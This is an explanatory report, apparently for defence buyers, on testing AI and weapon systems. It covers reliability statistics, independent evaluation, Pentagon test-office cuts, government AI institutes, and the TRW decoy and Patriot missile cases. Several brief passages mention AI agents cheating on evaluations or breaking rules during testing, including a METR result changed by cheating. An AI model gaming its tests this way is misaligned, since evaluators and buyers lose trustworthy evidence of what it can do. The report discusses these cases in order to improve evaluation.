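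Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether other evidence could fill the gap, such as a careful development process or a good record with similar products. They found that each kind adds some confidence and a combination adds more, but not nearly enough. Even if designers built a system that reliable, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time. They thought better statistics could not solve this because the evidence was too scarce.

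A false alarm rate of one in a million events is outside this extreme range. At 1,000 events a day, it means one false alarm about every 24,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would call moderate reliability, and a patient buyer could test for it. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the rate would have to fall to one in 365 million. Showing that the rate is below that level takes about 1.1 billion events without a false alarm, or 3,000 years at 1,000 events a day.

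In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still held. They also complained that many people cited them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, which they had never proposed. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. There may therefore be several ways around it, and companies selling to governments will probably suggest all of them.

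### A second sensor

The most appealing option is to require two sensors to agree. Suppose the second sensor is as good as the first, with a false alarm rate of one in a million. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm for the same event once in a trillion events. An alarm from both is then almost certainly real, even with only a 1 per cent chance of attack in the decade. But the pair misses about 0.2 per cent of attacks instead of 0.1 per cent, because a miss by either sensor blocks the alarm.

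All of this assumes that the two sensors' false alarms are independent. The table, which again uses illustrative inputs, shows what happens if some of one sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the other.

| Share of one sensor's false alarms that also fool the other | False alarm rate of the pair | Expected false alarms in ten years | Chance that an alarm is real |
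|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond coincidence | 1 in a million million | 0.000004 | 99.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.004 | 73% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 0.04 | 21% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million | 0.4 | 2.7% |

If just one false alarm in a hundred has a shared cause, the pair is 10,000 times worse than the independent calculation promises.

Testing will not easily reveal that two programs tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli give the example of two programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely turn up no joint failure, and the testers would be tempted to conclude that the programs were independent.

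John Knight and Nancy Leveson found experimental evidence that separately written programs share errors. They collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs, as Butler and Finelli recount. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and other researchers confirmed the result. Butler and Finelli think it is reasonable to assume that electrically isolated parts break down physically independently of each other, but not that design errors are independent, because design errors come from human reasoning and people make similar mistakes.

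For missile warning, the military pairs an infrared satellite with a radar so that one fault is unlikely to make both wrong. A government may lose much of that protection if the same AI model interprets both feeds, or if two models were trained on the same simulated attacks. A buyer should ask what the two channels have in common, including their training data and the people who labelled it.

### Simulation, prior evidence and proof

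Simulation can shorten the wait for events. If a computer can present an event and check the answer in a tenth of a second, three million events take three and a half days. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testers could establish even extreme reliability for a system that receives inputs slowly but can be tested quickly, although they thought such systems uncommon in real-time control. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. But the result then depends on the simulator and on what testers call the oracle, the means of deciding whether each answer was right. Suppose one real event in 100,000 is of a kind that the simulator's designers never thought of, and the classifier always mistakes it for a missile. The true false alarm rate is then at least ten times the claimed one, and running more simulated events will not reveal the error.

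Prior evidence can shorten a test. An assessor may have reasons to trust a product before the trials begin, and Bayes' rule can combine that trust with the results, but the assessor may start out too trusting. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, gives the example of being 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then finds the detailed belief that fits this statement and is least favourable to the product.

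Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a classifier's false alarm rate is one in ten million, and assigns the other 10 per cent to a rate of one in 100,000. After 300,000 clean trials, a tenth of the number that the zero-failure rule demanded, her confidence in the lower rate rises to 99.4 per cent. Now suppose that 1 percentage point of her initial 10 per cent doubt is for the possibility that the classifier has the higher rate but the trials are so alike that it will pass them all. Her confidence is then 98.4 per cent after 300,000 clean trials and 98.5 per cent after three million. After 30 million it falls to 82 per cent, because even a classifier with the lower rate should have raised about three false alarms by then, so a perfect record begins to suggest that something is wrong with the test.

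Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found this effect in examples from nuclear power and self-driving cars. They conclude that unless the assessor starts with enough confidence, a long run of successes will eventually reduce that confidence, making the testing futile. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that a starting belief can be conservative for one claim and not for another. A company could therefore truthfully call its analysis conservative even though it isn't conservative for the claim the buyer cares about.

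Formal proof avoids trials. Engineers write down in mathematics what the software must do and prove that the program does it. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, warn that this is practical only if designers build the system with proof in mind. The proof also covers only what the engineers wrote down, and nobody knows how to write a complete mathematical description of what a missile launch looks like in satellite data, which is why engineers train a classifier instead. Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around the model. Engineers might prove, for example, that the system cannot send a warning onward until two officers have confirmed it. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

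Where none of this is enough, regulators have sometimes accepted evidence of good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini described the civil aviation approach of the time as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, certifying the software by another, insufficient method. They later conceded that some people had called this a caricature. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but notes that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

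### A narrower role

The remaining option is to give the product a job that does not require extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear power stations, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a reactor needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible.

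The missile-warning classifier could have a similar role. It could mark which of the events officers already examine they should look at first, rather than declare an attack. With a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the company's claim, it would mark a harmless event about once every ten days and waste a few minutes of the officers' time. A buyer could check that rate by running the classifier for a month without a false alarm.

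The classifier has to stay in this narrower role, though. Littlewood and Strigini use an alarm system to show that the effect of replacing even one component is hard to judge, because the risk depends on missed alarms, false alarms and how operators respond to both. If officers gradually stop examining the events the classifier leaves unmarked, an attack it misses may get no human attention until another sensor picks it up. The buyer would then need the test with 3,000 staged attacks after all.

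## Independent evaluation: who runs the test and who pays

Someone has to stage those 3,000 attacks, run the classifier and decide whether it caught each one. If the vendor does all of this, the buyer is trusting the vendor for every number in the calculation. In an independent evaluation, the vendor does not control the design, conduct or publication. Few evaluations fully meet that definition, so it is more useful for a buyer to ask how independent a test was, and in which respects.

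### Five questions to ask about a test

A buyer can ask who chose the tasks, who ran them, who paid, what the evaluator could see, and who may publish the results. The drone gun maker in the earlier example could benefit from each of these arrangements without lying.

A vendor could choose slow drones and a clear sky for the test. If its own engineers ran the test, they would also settle small disputes, such as whether a miss counts if the power supply failed. One such ruling can change a result completely, as the treatment of cheating did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

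Who pays the auditor matters mostly because it can affect who gets the next contract. An auditor picked and paid by the vendor may report every fault it finds, but it knows the vendor could give next year's work to a competitor with gentler tests.

Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. With access only to outputs, they can question the model and read its answers, as any customer can. Logs also record the steps an agent took. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking can be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and only the full list of steps would reveal it. With access to the training data, evaluators can check whether it included the test questions. Access to the model's internals, meaning the numbers that make it up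 and its activity as it runs, lets specialists look for problems that the answers do not show.

The right to publish can matter even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a gun hits 14 drones out of 20 on average, and its maker hires five auditors to fire 20 shots each. By luck alone, the best of the five results will average a little over 16. If the maker can choose which report to release, the buyer sees an outside report of about 16 hits and never learns about the other four reports.

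### Five common arrangements

The table lists the arrangements in order of vendor control, from most to least. Contracts vary, so the entries describe the usual case.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tasks | Who runs them | Who pays | What the evaluator can see | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor system card | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Everything | Vendor |
| Vendor-paid audit | Vendor and auditor, by contract | Auditor | Vendor | What the contract allows | Usually the vendor |
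| Vendor-granted early access | Evaluator | Evaluator | Often the evaluator's own funders | What the vendor permits | Evaluator, within agreed limits |
| Government laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory | Taxpayer | What the vendor permits | Government |
| Statutory test office | Armed service, with the office's approval | Armed service | Taxpayer | The department's test data; the model's internals only if the vendor agrees | Office, which reports to Congress |

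A system card is the report an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe the developer's own tests. It is the least independent kind of evidence but can still be very informative, because nobody else can see as much of the model. A vendor also has little reason to invent faults, so a sensible buyer will take seriously the weaknesses a vendor admits in a system card and look for other evidence of the strengths it claims.

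Vendor-paid audits are likely to become more common. In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement to adopt internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. Tam's *United States* explains that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits will check whether a developer complies with the state's safety law, but not whether its model helps an air-defence officer.

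The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. This is an overstatement, since government laboratories test some models too. The paper proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and fund them independently, which would still give them less reason to be lenient in order to win the next contract.

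An outside group that gets early access to a model without being paid still depends on the company that makes it. The group can use its own tasks and counting rules, but AP notes that the big AI companies can limit what it sees or stop working with it. A group that hopes to test next year's model therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

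The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the American example of the last row. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of faulty weapons, including the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. By law the director reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress, so a general who favours a weapon cannot block a critical report before it reaches them.

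The office does not conduct most of the tests. POGO, a watchdog group that supports the office, describes the procedure in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. For each programme on its oversight list, the office approves the test plan, confirms that the tests took place as planned, and judges the results. The law keeps the manufacturer out of operational tests to prevent it from influencing them. The military cannot build more than a small first batch, often a tenth of the total, until Congress has the office's report on whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

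The law ensures that someone outside the programme records a weapon's faults, but the report does not bind anyone. The defence secretary can still order full production of a weapon with serious known faults, and Congress can pay for it, as both did with the F-35 fighter.

The law gives the office less protection from its own department. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

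Hegseth cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of the 126, 106 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The number had risen to 45 by September 2025, Military Times reports. The oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years.

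The remaining action officers, who each follow a set of programmes, told GAO they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They identified electronic warfare, the jamming and deceiving of radars and radios, as one gap. The order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data, and the officers could not access that data for about two months. Hegseth also abolished the civilian deputy director posts. The deputies had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which presumably helped when they had to report a weapon's failure to a general.

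Two of the changes bear directly on AI and nuclear warning. The office lost its directorate for networks, space and missile defence, and its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The head of the second directorate had sponsored *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to build a common testing tool for military AI. But the office also set up new units for cyber and space, and staffed them faster than most of its other work.

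The office dropped operational testing of the Army's new rifle, the XM7, from its list, for example, and kept only live-fire testing, which measures how lethal a weapon is or how well it survives attack. Its most recent annual report had already found that the rifle with its computerised sight had a low probability of getting through a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. POGO notes that nobody would then be checking for the office whether a squad fights better when each soldier carries 140 of the new rounds than when each carries 210 of the old.

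### The middle tier of acquisition

The middle tier of acquisition speeds up the prototyping or fielding of equipment by skipping many of the usual steps. It falls outside the test office's formal mandate, which covers programmes above a cost threshold and any others that the defence secretary designates as major. The office's director can choose to add more programmes to its list. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch the middle tier more closely, yet by February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts.

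Action officers told GAO they worried that the armed services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require. These officers worked in an office that had just lost most of its staff, and GAO did not report a case of a service choosing the route for that reason. It also did not report a case of troops receiving a weapon with a fault that the office would have caught, but such a case would be hard to find because nobody documents such faults.

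AI purchases can also avoid the office's review simply by being small. Even at their ceiling, the four awards of July 2025 were worth far less than a fighter or submarine programme. A language model could reach a million users without becoming a major weapon programme, and the office would then review it only if someone chose to add it to the list.

### The department's case for the cuts

Hegseth's memo said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good weapons. He estimated that cutting them would save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he made a broader argument, quoted in Military Times, that "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops do not have to fight with old equipment.

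This is partly true. Programmes have blamed delays on problems found during testing. The oversight list also shrank partly because some programmes had finished their tests, others had merged or ended, and the office itself had decided that some no longer needed oversight.

Late discovery of problems is also a reason to test sooner. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with the practice of leading companies, which involve testers from the start and test repeatedly in small rounds. It found little of this in the rules for major or middle-tier programmes and made 13 recommendations. The department and the services accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Some of the promised revisions are not due until January 2028.

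The department sent GAO only technical comments on the 2026 review, and GAO made no formal recommendations for it to accept or reject. The test office told GAO that it was analysing its workforce and workload. The office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts affected testing.

By the end of July 2026 the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its website (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) and asked for the analysis behind the $300 million figure. The law they quote requires the director to give Congress a version of each report that anyone may read, and they argue that Congress always meant the public to have it. Withholding new reports is defensible, since an adversary could piece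 together a weapon's weaknesses from many details that are harmless on their own. That hardly justifies removing reports that had been public for years, because any serious adversary will have copied them. For other governments considering buying American equipment, these reports were among the few assessments that neither the seller nor the programme had written.

### The American and British AI institutes

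Some governments also test AI models in their own laboratories. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the autumn of 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISSI tests advanced models and their safeguards, and writes guidance. With two security agencies, it recently issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents break the rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

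The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British technology ministry, does similar work and has published results on how well models can attack computer networks. Its budget is about eight times the American centre's $10 million a year.

Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model. In Britain, access depends on the companies' agreement. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order states it creates no licence or permit requirement. By August the White House had settled the framework for testing models' hacking abilities and kept it voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc,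 2026).

As AP points out, the government tests car safety by crashing cars into walls with dummies inside and publishing the results. It doesn't need the maker's consent, because anyone can buy a car. Anyone can also buy access to a released AI model, but not to an unreleased model, a version with its safeguards switched off, or the developer's logs.

A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency each covered model before release, with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. The bill went to committee and is not law.

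These institutes mostly test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether its safeguards hold. A model could pass every such test and still be no use to a duty officer. A NIST programme from July 2026 comes closer to what a buyer needs, because it grades performance in selected areas on data that NIST keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

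A government laboratory may be independent of the vendor but still depend on a government that wants favourable results. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the American centre and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials were to move there. The White House could soften findings to please the industry, as critics fear, and being closer to the president could also bring the centre more money and attention, as others think.

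The centre is more exposed than the operational test office because no statute establishes it. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The test office's experience suggests that a statute would do more to protect the centre's existence than to protect its staff.

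### A test harness for any vendor's model

In March 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for an evaluation harness, in a project called MYSTIC DEPOT. A harness is software that connects to an AI system, gives it a fixed set of tasks and scores the results in the same way for every vendor. It could make independent testing much cheaper. Few disputed the need for it. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* identifies the lack of proper evaluation as the core problem in the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* adds that the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, particularly for open-ended uses.

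The request, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) quotes at length, had two parts. One was the harness, which had to run on unclassified systems, classified clouds and computers with no outside connection. It also had to imitate a failing network, launch automated attacks on the model, and test new versions as they arrived. Experts would use it to compare people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. According to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the aim was to find out whether the combination does better than either alone.

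The other part was a method for writing benchmarks, the sets of tasks used in the tests. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, bidders had to show how to break a mission into measurable tasks, set clear scoring rules, and establish a baseline with open models. The benchmarks also had to resist gaming and separate good systems from mediocre ones. These requirements would supply much of what the "decision speed" claim lacked.

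The design does well on the five questions. The government would define the criteria, pay for the tests and run them on its own networks, where it could use secret material that no vendor sees. Access would be weaker, since a harness connects to a model from outside and would mostly record its behaviour. Asking industry to build the harness is also risky, because a company that sells models, or a close partner of one, could end up helping to write the test. The government could deal with this by barring such bidders or by writing the final questions itself.

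Bidders had 13 days to respond, until 24 March. Neither office appears to have announced an award since, and a project that spans top-secret work may well proceed without a public announcement. Buyers cannot yet ask vendors for a MYSTIC DEPOT score.

### Khlaaf's argument and the replies to it

Heidy Khlaaf regards independent assessment as a long-standing requirement and says the Pentagon has had rigorous procedures for it since the 1980s. She thinks the department is now signalling that it wants AI adopted faster without them. She told DefenseScoop, in remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the July 2025 awards allowed. Based on public test results, she thought the four companies' models would probably fall short of the usual standard for critical military work.

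Khlaaf also cited xAI's model Grok, which praised Adolf Hitler that month after the company changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. She concluded that a company, or an adversary, can always nudge a model towards a particular view.

Her general point is strong because it only asks AI companies to meet a rule that already applies to others. Two of her claims go further than the evidence. The first concerns whether models meet the standard, which depends on the job. A model that is unfit to assess a missile launch may be fit to summarise a maintenance manual. The second is that independent assessment "guarantees that no aspect of the system's pipeline is compromised", which no test can guarantee. An outside evaluator who had tested Grok the week before would have passed a version that no longer existed a week later. The Grok example is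 better evidence for letting evaluators see the system prompt and for testing again after every change.

One reply to Khlaaf is that the evaluators are not good enough. Gottheimer says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, and the Pentagon's own test office has lost many of its experts. These problems are real and would take years to fix. They matter less when the test is counting how many staged attacks a classifier catches, because the armed forces already have people who understand missile warning. Governments find it much harder to hire people who understand language models, who are needed to read an agent's logs for signs of cheating. In either case, the shortage is a better reason to pay for evaluators than to accept the vendor's claims.

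Secrecy is a harder problem. Testers usually handle it by running the model where the secret data is kept, on machines that the government controls. This works if the vendor is willing to install its model there, as several now do on classified networks. It fails if the model runs only on the vendor's servers, because the vendor then receives every secret question. Even a perfect secret test does not help the public, or an allied government without clearance, judge the claim. The most they can hope for is a short unclassified statement of what the testers measured and found. Buyers can secure access to logs and internals more easily in the contract, before they have paid.

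The last reply is that people will die because of the delay. How much harm delay does depends on how well the weapon works, which the test is meant to establish. Suppose a unit faces 50 enemy drones a month. The marines in the earlier example hit 40 per cent of drones with their present weapons, and the new gun hits 78 per cent. At those rates, each month of testing lets through 19 drones that the gun would have stopped, or 114 over six months. But if the gun hits only 30 per cent in rain and under jamming, fielding it at once would let through five more drones a month than keeping the present weapons, and it might also shoot at friendly drones.

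A force at war can give the gun to a few units of ordinary users early and have independent testers record what happens. The buyer would then have real evidence before paying for thousands. Delay is a weaker argument against testing missile-warning systems first, because the existing satellites, radars and officers keep working while the testers finish.

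## Realistic conditions: how military systems perform outside the test

A trial with front-line units is better evidence than a demonstration on a range, but only if the trial reproduces the difficulties of war. A seller can truthfully call a test "realistic" when it copied only one feature of combat, so buyers do better to ask about each condition separately.

### Six kinds of realism

The table applies six conditions to the drone gun from the earlier examples.

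| Condition | An easy test | A harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Drone models that the maker used in training | Models the maker has never seen, with birds among them |
| Weather and terrain | Clear sky over flat ground | Fog, snow, low sun, and drones that appear from behind trees |
| Communications | A full connection to the radar and the maker's servers | Jammed radios and late or missing radar data |
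| Time pressure | One drone at a time | Eight drones in a minute, on the crew's third night with little sleep |
| Users | The maker's engineers | Marines who have taken the ordinary training course |
| Opponent | Drones on known paths | People who watch the gun work and change their tactics to beat it |

A test can include five of these conditions and still omit the one that matters. Conditions can also do more harm together than separately. The gun may be able to rely on radar data in fog and on its camera during jamming, but fog and jamming together could leave it without either.

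Six conditions with an easy and a hard setting each give 64 combinations, and firing 20 shots in each combination takes 1,280 shots. Statisticians can cut this to 320 by choosing 16 combinations in which each setting appears equally often with every setting of the other conditions. The test still shows how much each condition matters by itself, but testers can't always tell which pair of conditions caused trouble together, so they may need a few more shots to find out. This method is called design of experiments, and the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) recommends it for getting the most from scarce test resources.

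### What American ranges cannot yet imitate

Testers often lack the means to create the harder conditions. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged the testing in 26 evaluations and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Some troops had received equipment before any operational test. In other cases the tested version differed from the one in the field, or the range could not stage a realistic mission. When the office approved a test plan, it often attached conditions, commonly because there was too little testing in arctic and tropical environments.

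The office had enough evidence to judge whether 11 systems were effective. It found four effective, four partly effective and three not effective. The share that were effective, 36 per cent, was lower than the 53 per cent of the previous nine years. But with only 11 systems the 95 per cent interval runs from about 11 to 69 per cent, so the difference doesn't establish that American weapons are getting worse. Still, the results from both periods give buyers reason to doubt that a product that met its specification will work in the field.

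The *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter of DOT&E's report lists what the test ranges need. They need more airspace for long-range weapons, more transmitters to imitate a crowded, jammed radio spectrum, and replica enemy vehicles that reflect radar correctly and carry the camouflage and decoys a real crew would use. The need for realistic replicas matters a great deal for AI, because testing a classifier only on vehicles in plain view doesn't show how well it recognises vehicles that somebody is trying to hide.

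Simulation can fill some of the gaps, but the office warns that the strongest adversaries are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated, detailed models of them. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated for operational tests.

Much of the office's advice on AI concerns capabilities the Pentagon still has to build. It recommends a simulated range for autonomous systems, where their real hardware and software would run against an artificial battlefield. It also wants more people with skills in software integration and data analysis, so that testers can quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It argues that wider use of AI makes it more important to measure how tired, overloaded or frustrated operators become, which testers can often learn only by asking them.

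### Why a classifier gets worse when its inputs change

An accuracy figure for a classifier applies to cases like the ones in the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program scores patches of ground in infrared video for how much each one looks like a vehicle. In the maker's test data, patches with a vehicle score 70 on average and empty patches score 40. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The maker sets the alarm to go off at 55, halfway between the averages.

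| Conditions | Average score, vehicles | Average score, empty ground | Vehicles detected | False alarms on empty ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's test data | 70 | 40 | 93% | 7% |
| Rain cools the vehicles | 55 | 40 | 50% | 7% |
| Sun heats the rocks | 70 | 55 | 93% | 50% |
| Rain, with the alarm reset to 47.5 | 55 | 40 | 77% | 23% |

The program is identical in the first three rows. In the last row, the operators lower the alarm threshold, which recovers many of the missed vehicles but triples the false alarms. Lowering the threshold cannot restore the original performance because the rain has removed part of the difference the program relied on. Training on rainy video may help if the video contains other clues, such as the vehicles' shape.

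The program may also give no sign that anything is wrong. Many classifiers display a confidence with each alarm. If half of all patches contain a vehicle, then by Bayes' rule a patch that scores 60 has an 82 per cent chance of containing one in the maker's data, but only a 41 per cent chance among the hot rocks. The display will still read 82 per cent there, because the program calculates its confidence from the data it learned on.

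The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of conditions. If the maker tests in nine dry hours for every rainy one, the program detects 89 per cent of vehicles. Where it rains six hours in ten, it detects 67 per cent. A buyer can work out the lower rate before the purchase only if the maker reports results for each condition separately.

### Telling a warhead from decoys

Target-recognition software depended on expected data long before the present generation of AI. An interceptor that meets an enemy missile in space has to pick out the warhead from any decoys around it. In the 1990s the American company TRW wrote software for this job, as a subcontractor to a company that later became part of Boeing. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), the software extracted certain features from each object's infrared signal and compared them with the expected features it had been given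 for a warhead and for each type of decoy. It then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

In June 1997 a rocket carried Boeing's sensor into space, where it recorded signals from a mock warhead and several decoys for tens of seconds. TRW later ran its software on those signals. In August the contractors reported that the software had picked out the mock warhead, and they called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent".

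The body of the same report disclosed that the sensor had not cooled properly, its power supply had added noise, and it had often detected objects that were not there. Boeing later defended the word "excellent" by telling GAO that no other sensor it knew of could have produced useful data while running so hot. That may be true, but a reader of the summary would not have taken "excellent" to mean better than other sensors would have done at that temperature.

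The contractors disclosed further limits in writing over the next eight months. In December they told the programme office that another object had risen sharply in the ranking just before the objects left the sensor's view. In a real interception, the software could have chosen that object as the target. TRW then changed the model that generated the expected features, and after that the software selected the mock warhead. In April 1998 the contractors disclosed that the original claim rested on about a third of the signals from the flight, and that TRW had reduced the expected features to match that third.

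TRW said the software version available for its 60-day report could not process all the signals. Company officials told GAO that a later version had processed a larger set and still picked the mock warhead, but GAO found no analysis of that larger set in the August report. The April report added a few seconds from the end of the flight but nothing from the beginning, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating.

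GAO concluded that the contractors' reports, taken together, let the responsible officials understand the key results and limitations. A former TRW engineer, Nira Schwartz, had sued the company, alleging that it misled the government about the software. The Justice Department investigated but did not join her case. A team of scientists from federally funded research centres also reviewed the software, found it well designed with some weaknesses, and got essentially the same results as TRW. But the team relied on signals that Boeing had already processed and on expected features that TRW had supplied. GAO therefore judged that the team had neither proved nor disproved the claim, and that nobody had verified it independently.

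The reviewers also gave a warning that applies to any classifier. TRW's software used as much prior knowledge as possible about how the warhead and decoys differed, and that knowledge might not be available in war. An enemy can build decoys that nobody has measured, so success against objects the designers had described in advance was weak evidence of how the software would perform against unfamiliar ones.

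Later tests were easier in this respect. An independent panel advised that hitting a warhead was difficult enough without decoys, and the programme manager limited the early interception tests to one decoy, a large balloon. Solving one problem at a time is a sensible way to develop an interceptor, but a hit in one of those tests would have shown that the interceptor could steer, and very little about whether it could tell a warhead from a good decoy.

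### The Patriot missile in 1991

The Patriot was the first ballistic missile defence system used in combat. During the Gulf War, crews in Israel and Saudi Arabia fired it at Iraq's Al-Hussein, a Soviet Scud that Iraq had lengthened to fly farther. On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush visited the Raytheon factory that made the Patriot and announced that the system had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992). Estimates of the Patriot's success fell over the next year and a half. The table lists Bush's claim, the Army figures that Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues collected for a panel of physicists in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999), and the result of GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992).

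| Date | Share of Scuds engaged | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | 98% | Interceptions, according to the president |
| March 1991 | 96% | Successes, according to the Army |
| May 1991 | 69% | Successes, according to the Army |
| April 1992 | 59% | Successes in the Army's second study |
| April 1992 | 25% | Warheads that the Army had high confidence it had destroyed |
| September 1992 | 9% | Engagements with strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, according to GAO |

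The last figure is often mistaken for a success rate. Crews fired at least one Patriot at each of about 44 Scuds. The Army had high confidence that it had destroyed 11 warheads, and GAO found strong evidence for about four of these, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. The evidence for the other seven was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The Patriot may have destroyed more than four warheads, but GAO concluded that the Army had not collected the data needed to tell.

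The Patriot's computer gave its crews misleading reports of kills. It recorded a probable kill when the missile exploded near the target's calculated position. But according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance required to destroy a warhead, so the computer could record a probable kill when the explosion was too far away to destroy the target.

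Evidence on the ground was also poor. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO testimony to Congress, said that an Army laboratory's report had assumed a warhead was destroyed in the air unless somebody found damage on the ground, but some units never looked for any. One engineer examined the sites in Saudi Arabia days or weeks after each impact, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. His draft report covered about a third of the engagements there. The other main source was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls with crews, who had at times reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles.

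The Army also had no comparison with Scuds that no Patriot had engaged. Some of those came down as duds, or with warheads that only partly burned. If a crew had fired at one of them, the Army would have counted the dud as evidence of a kill.

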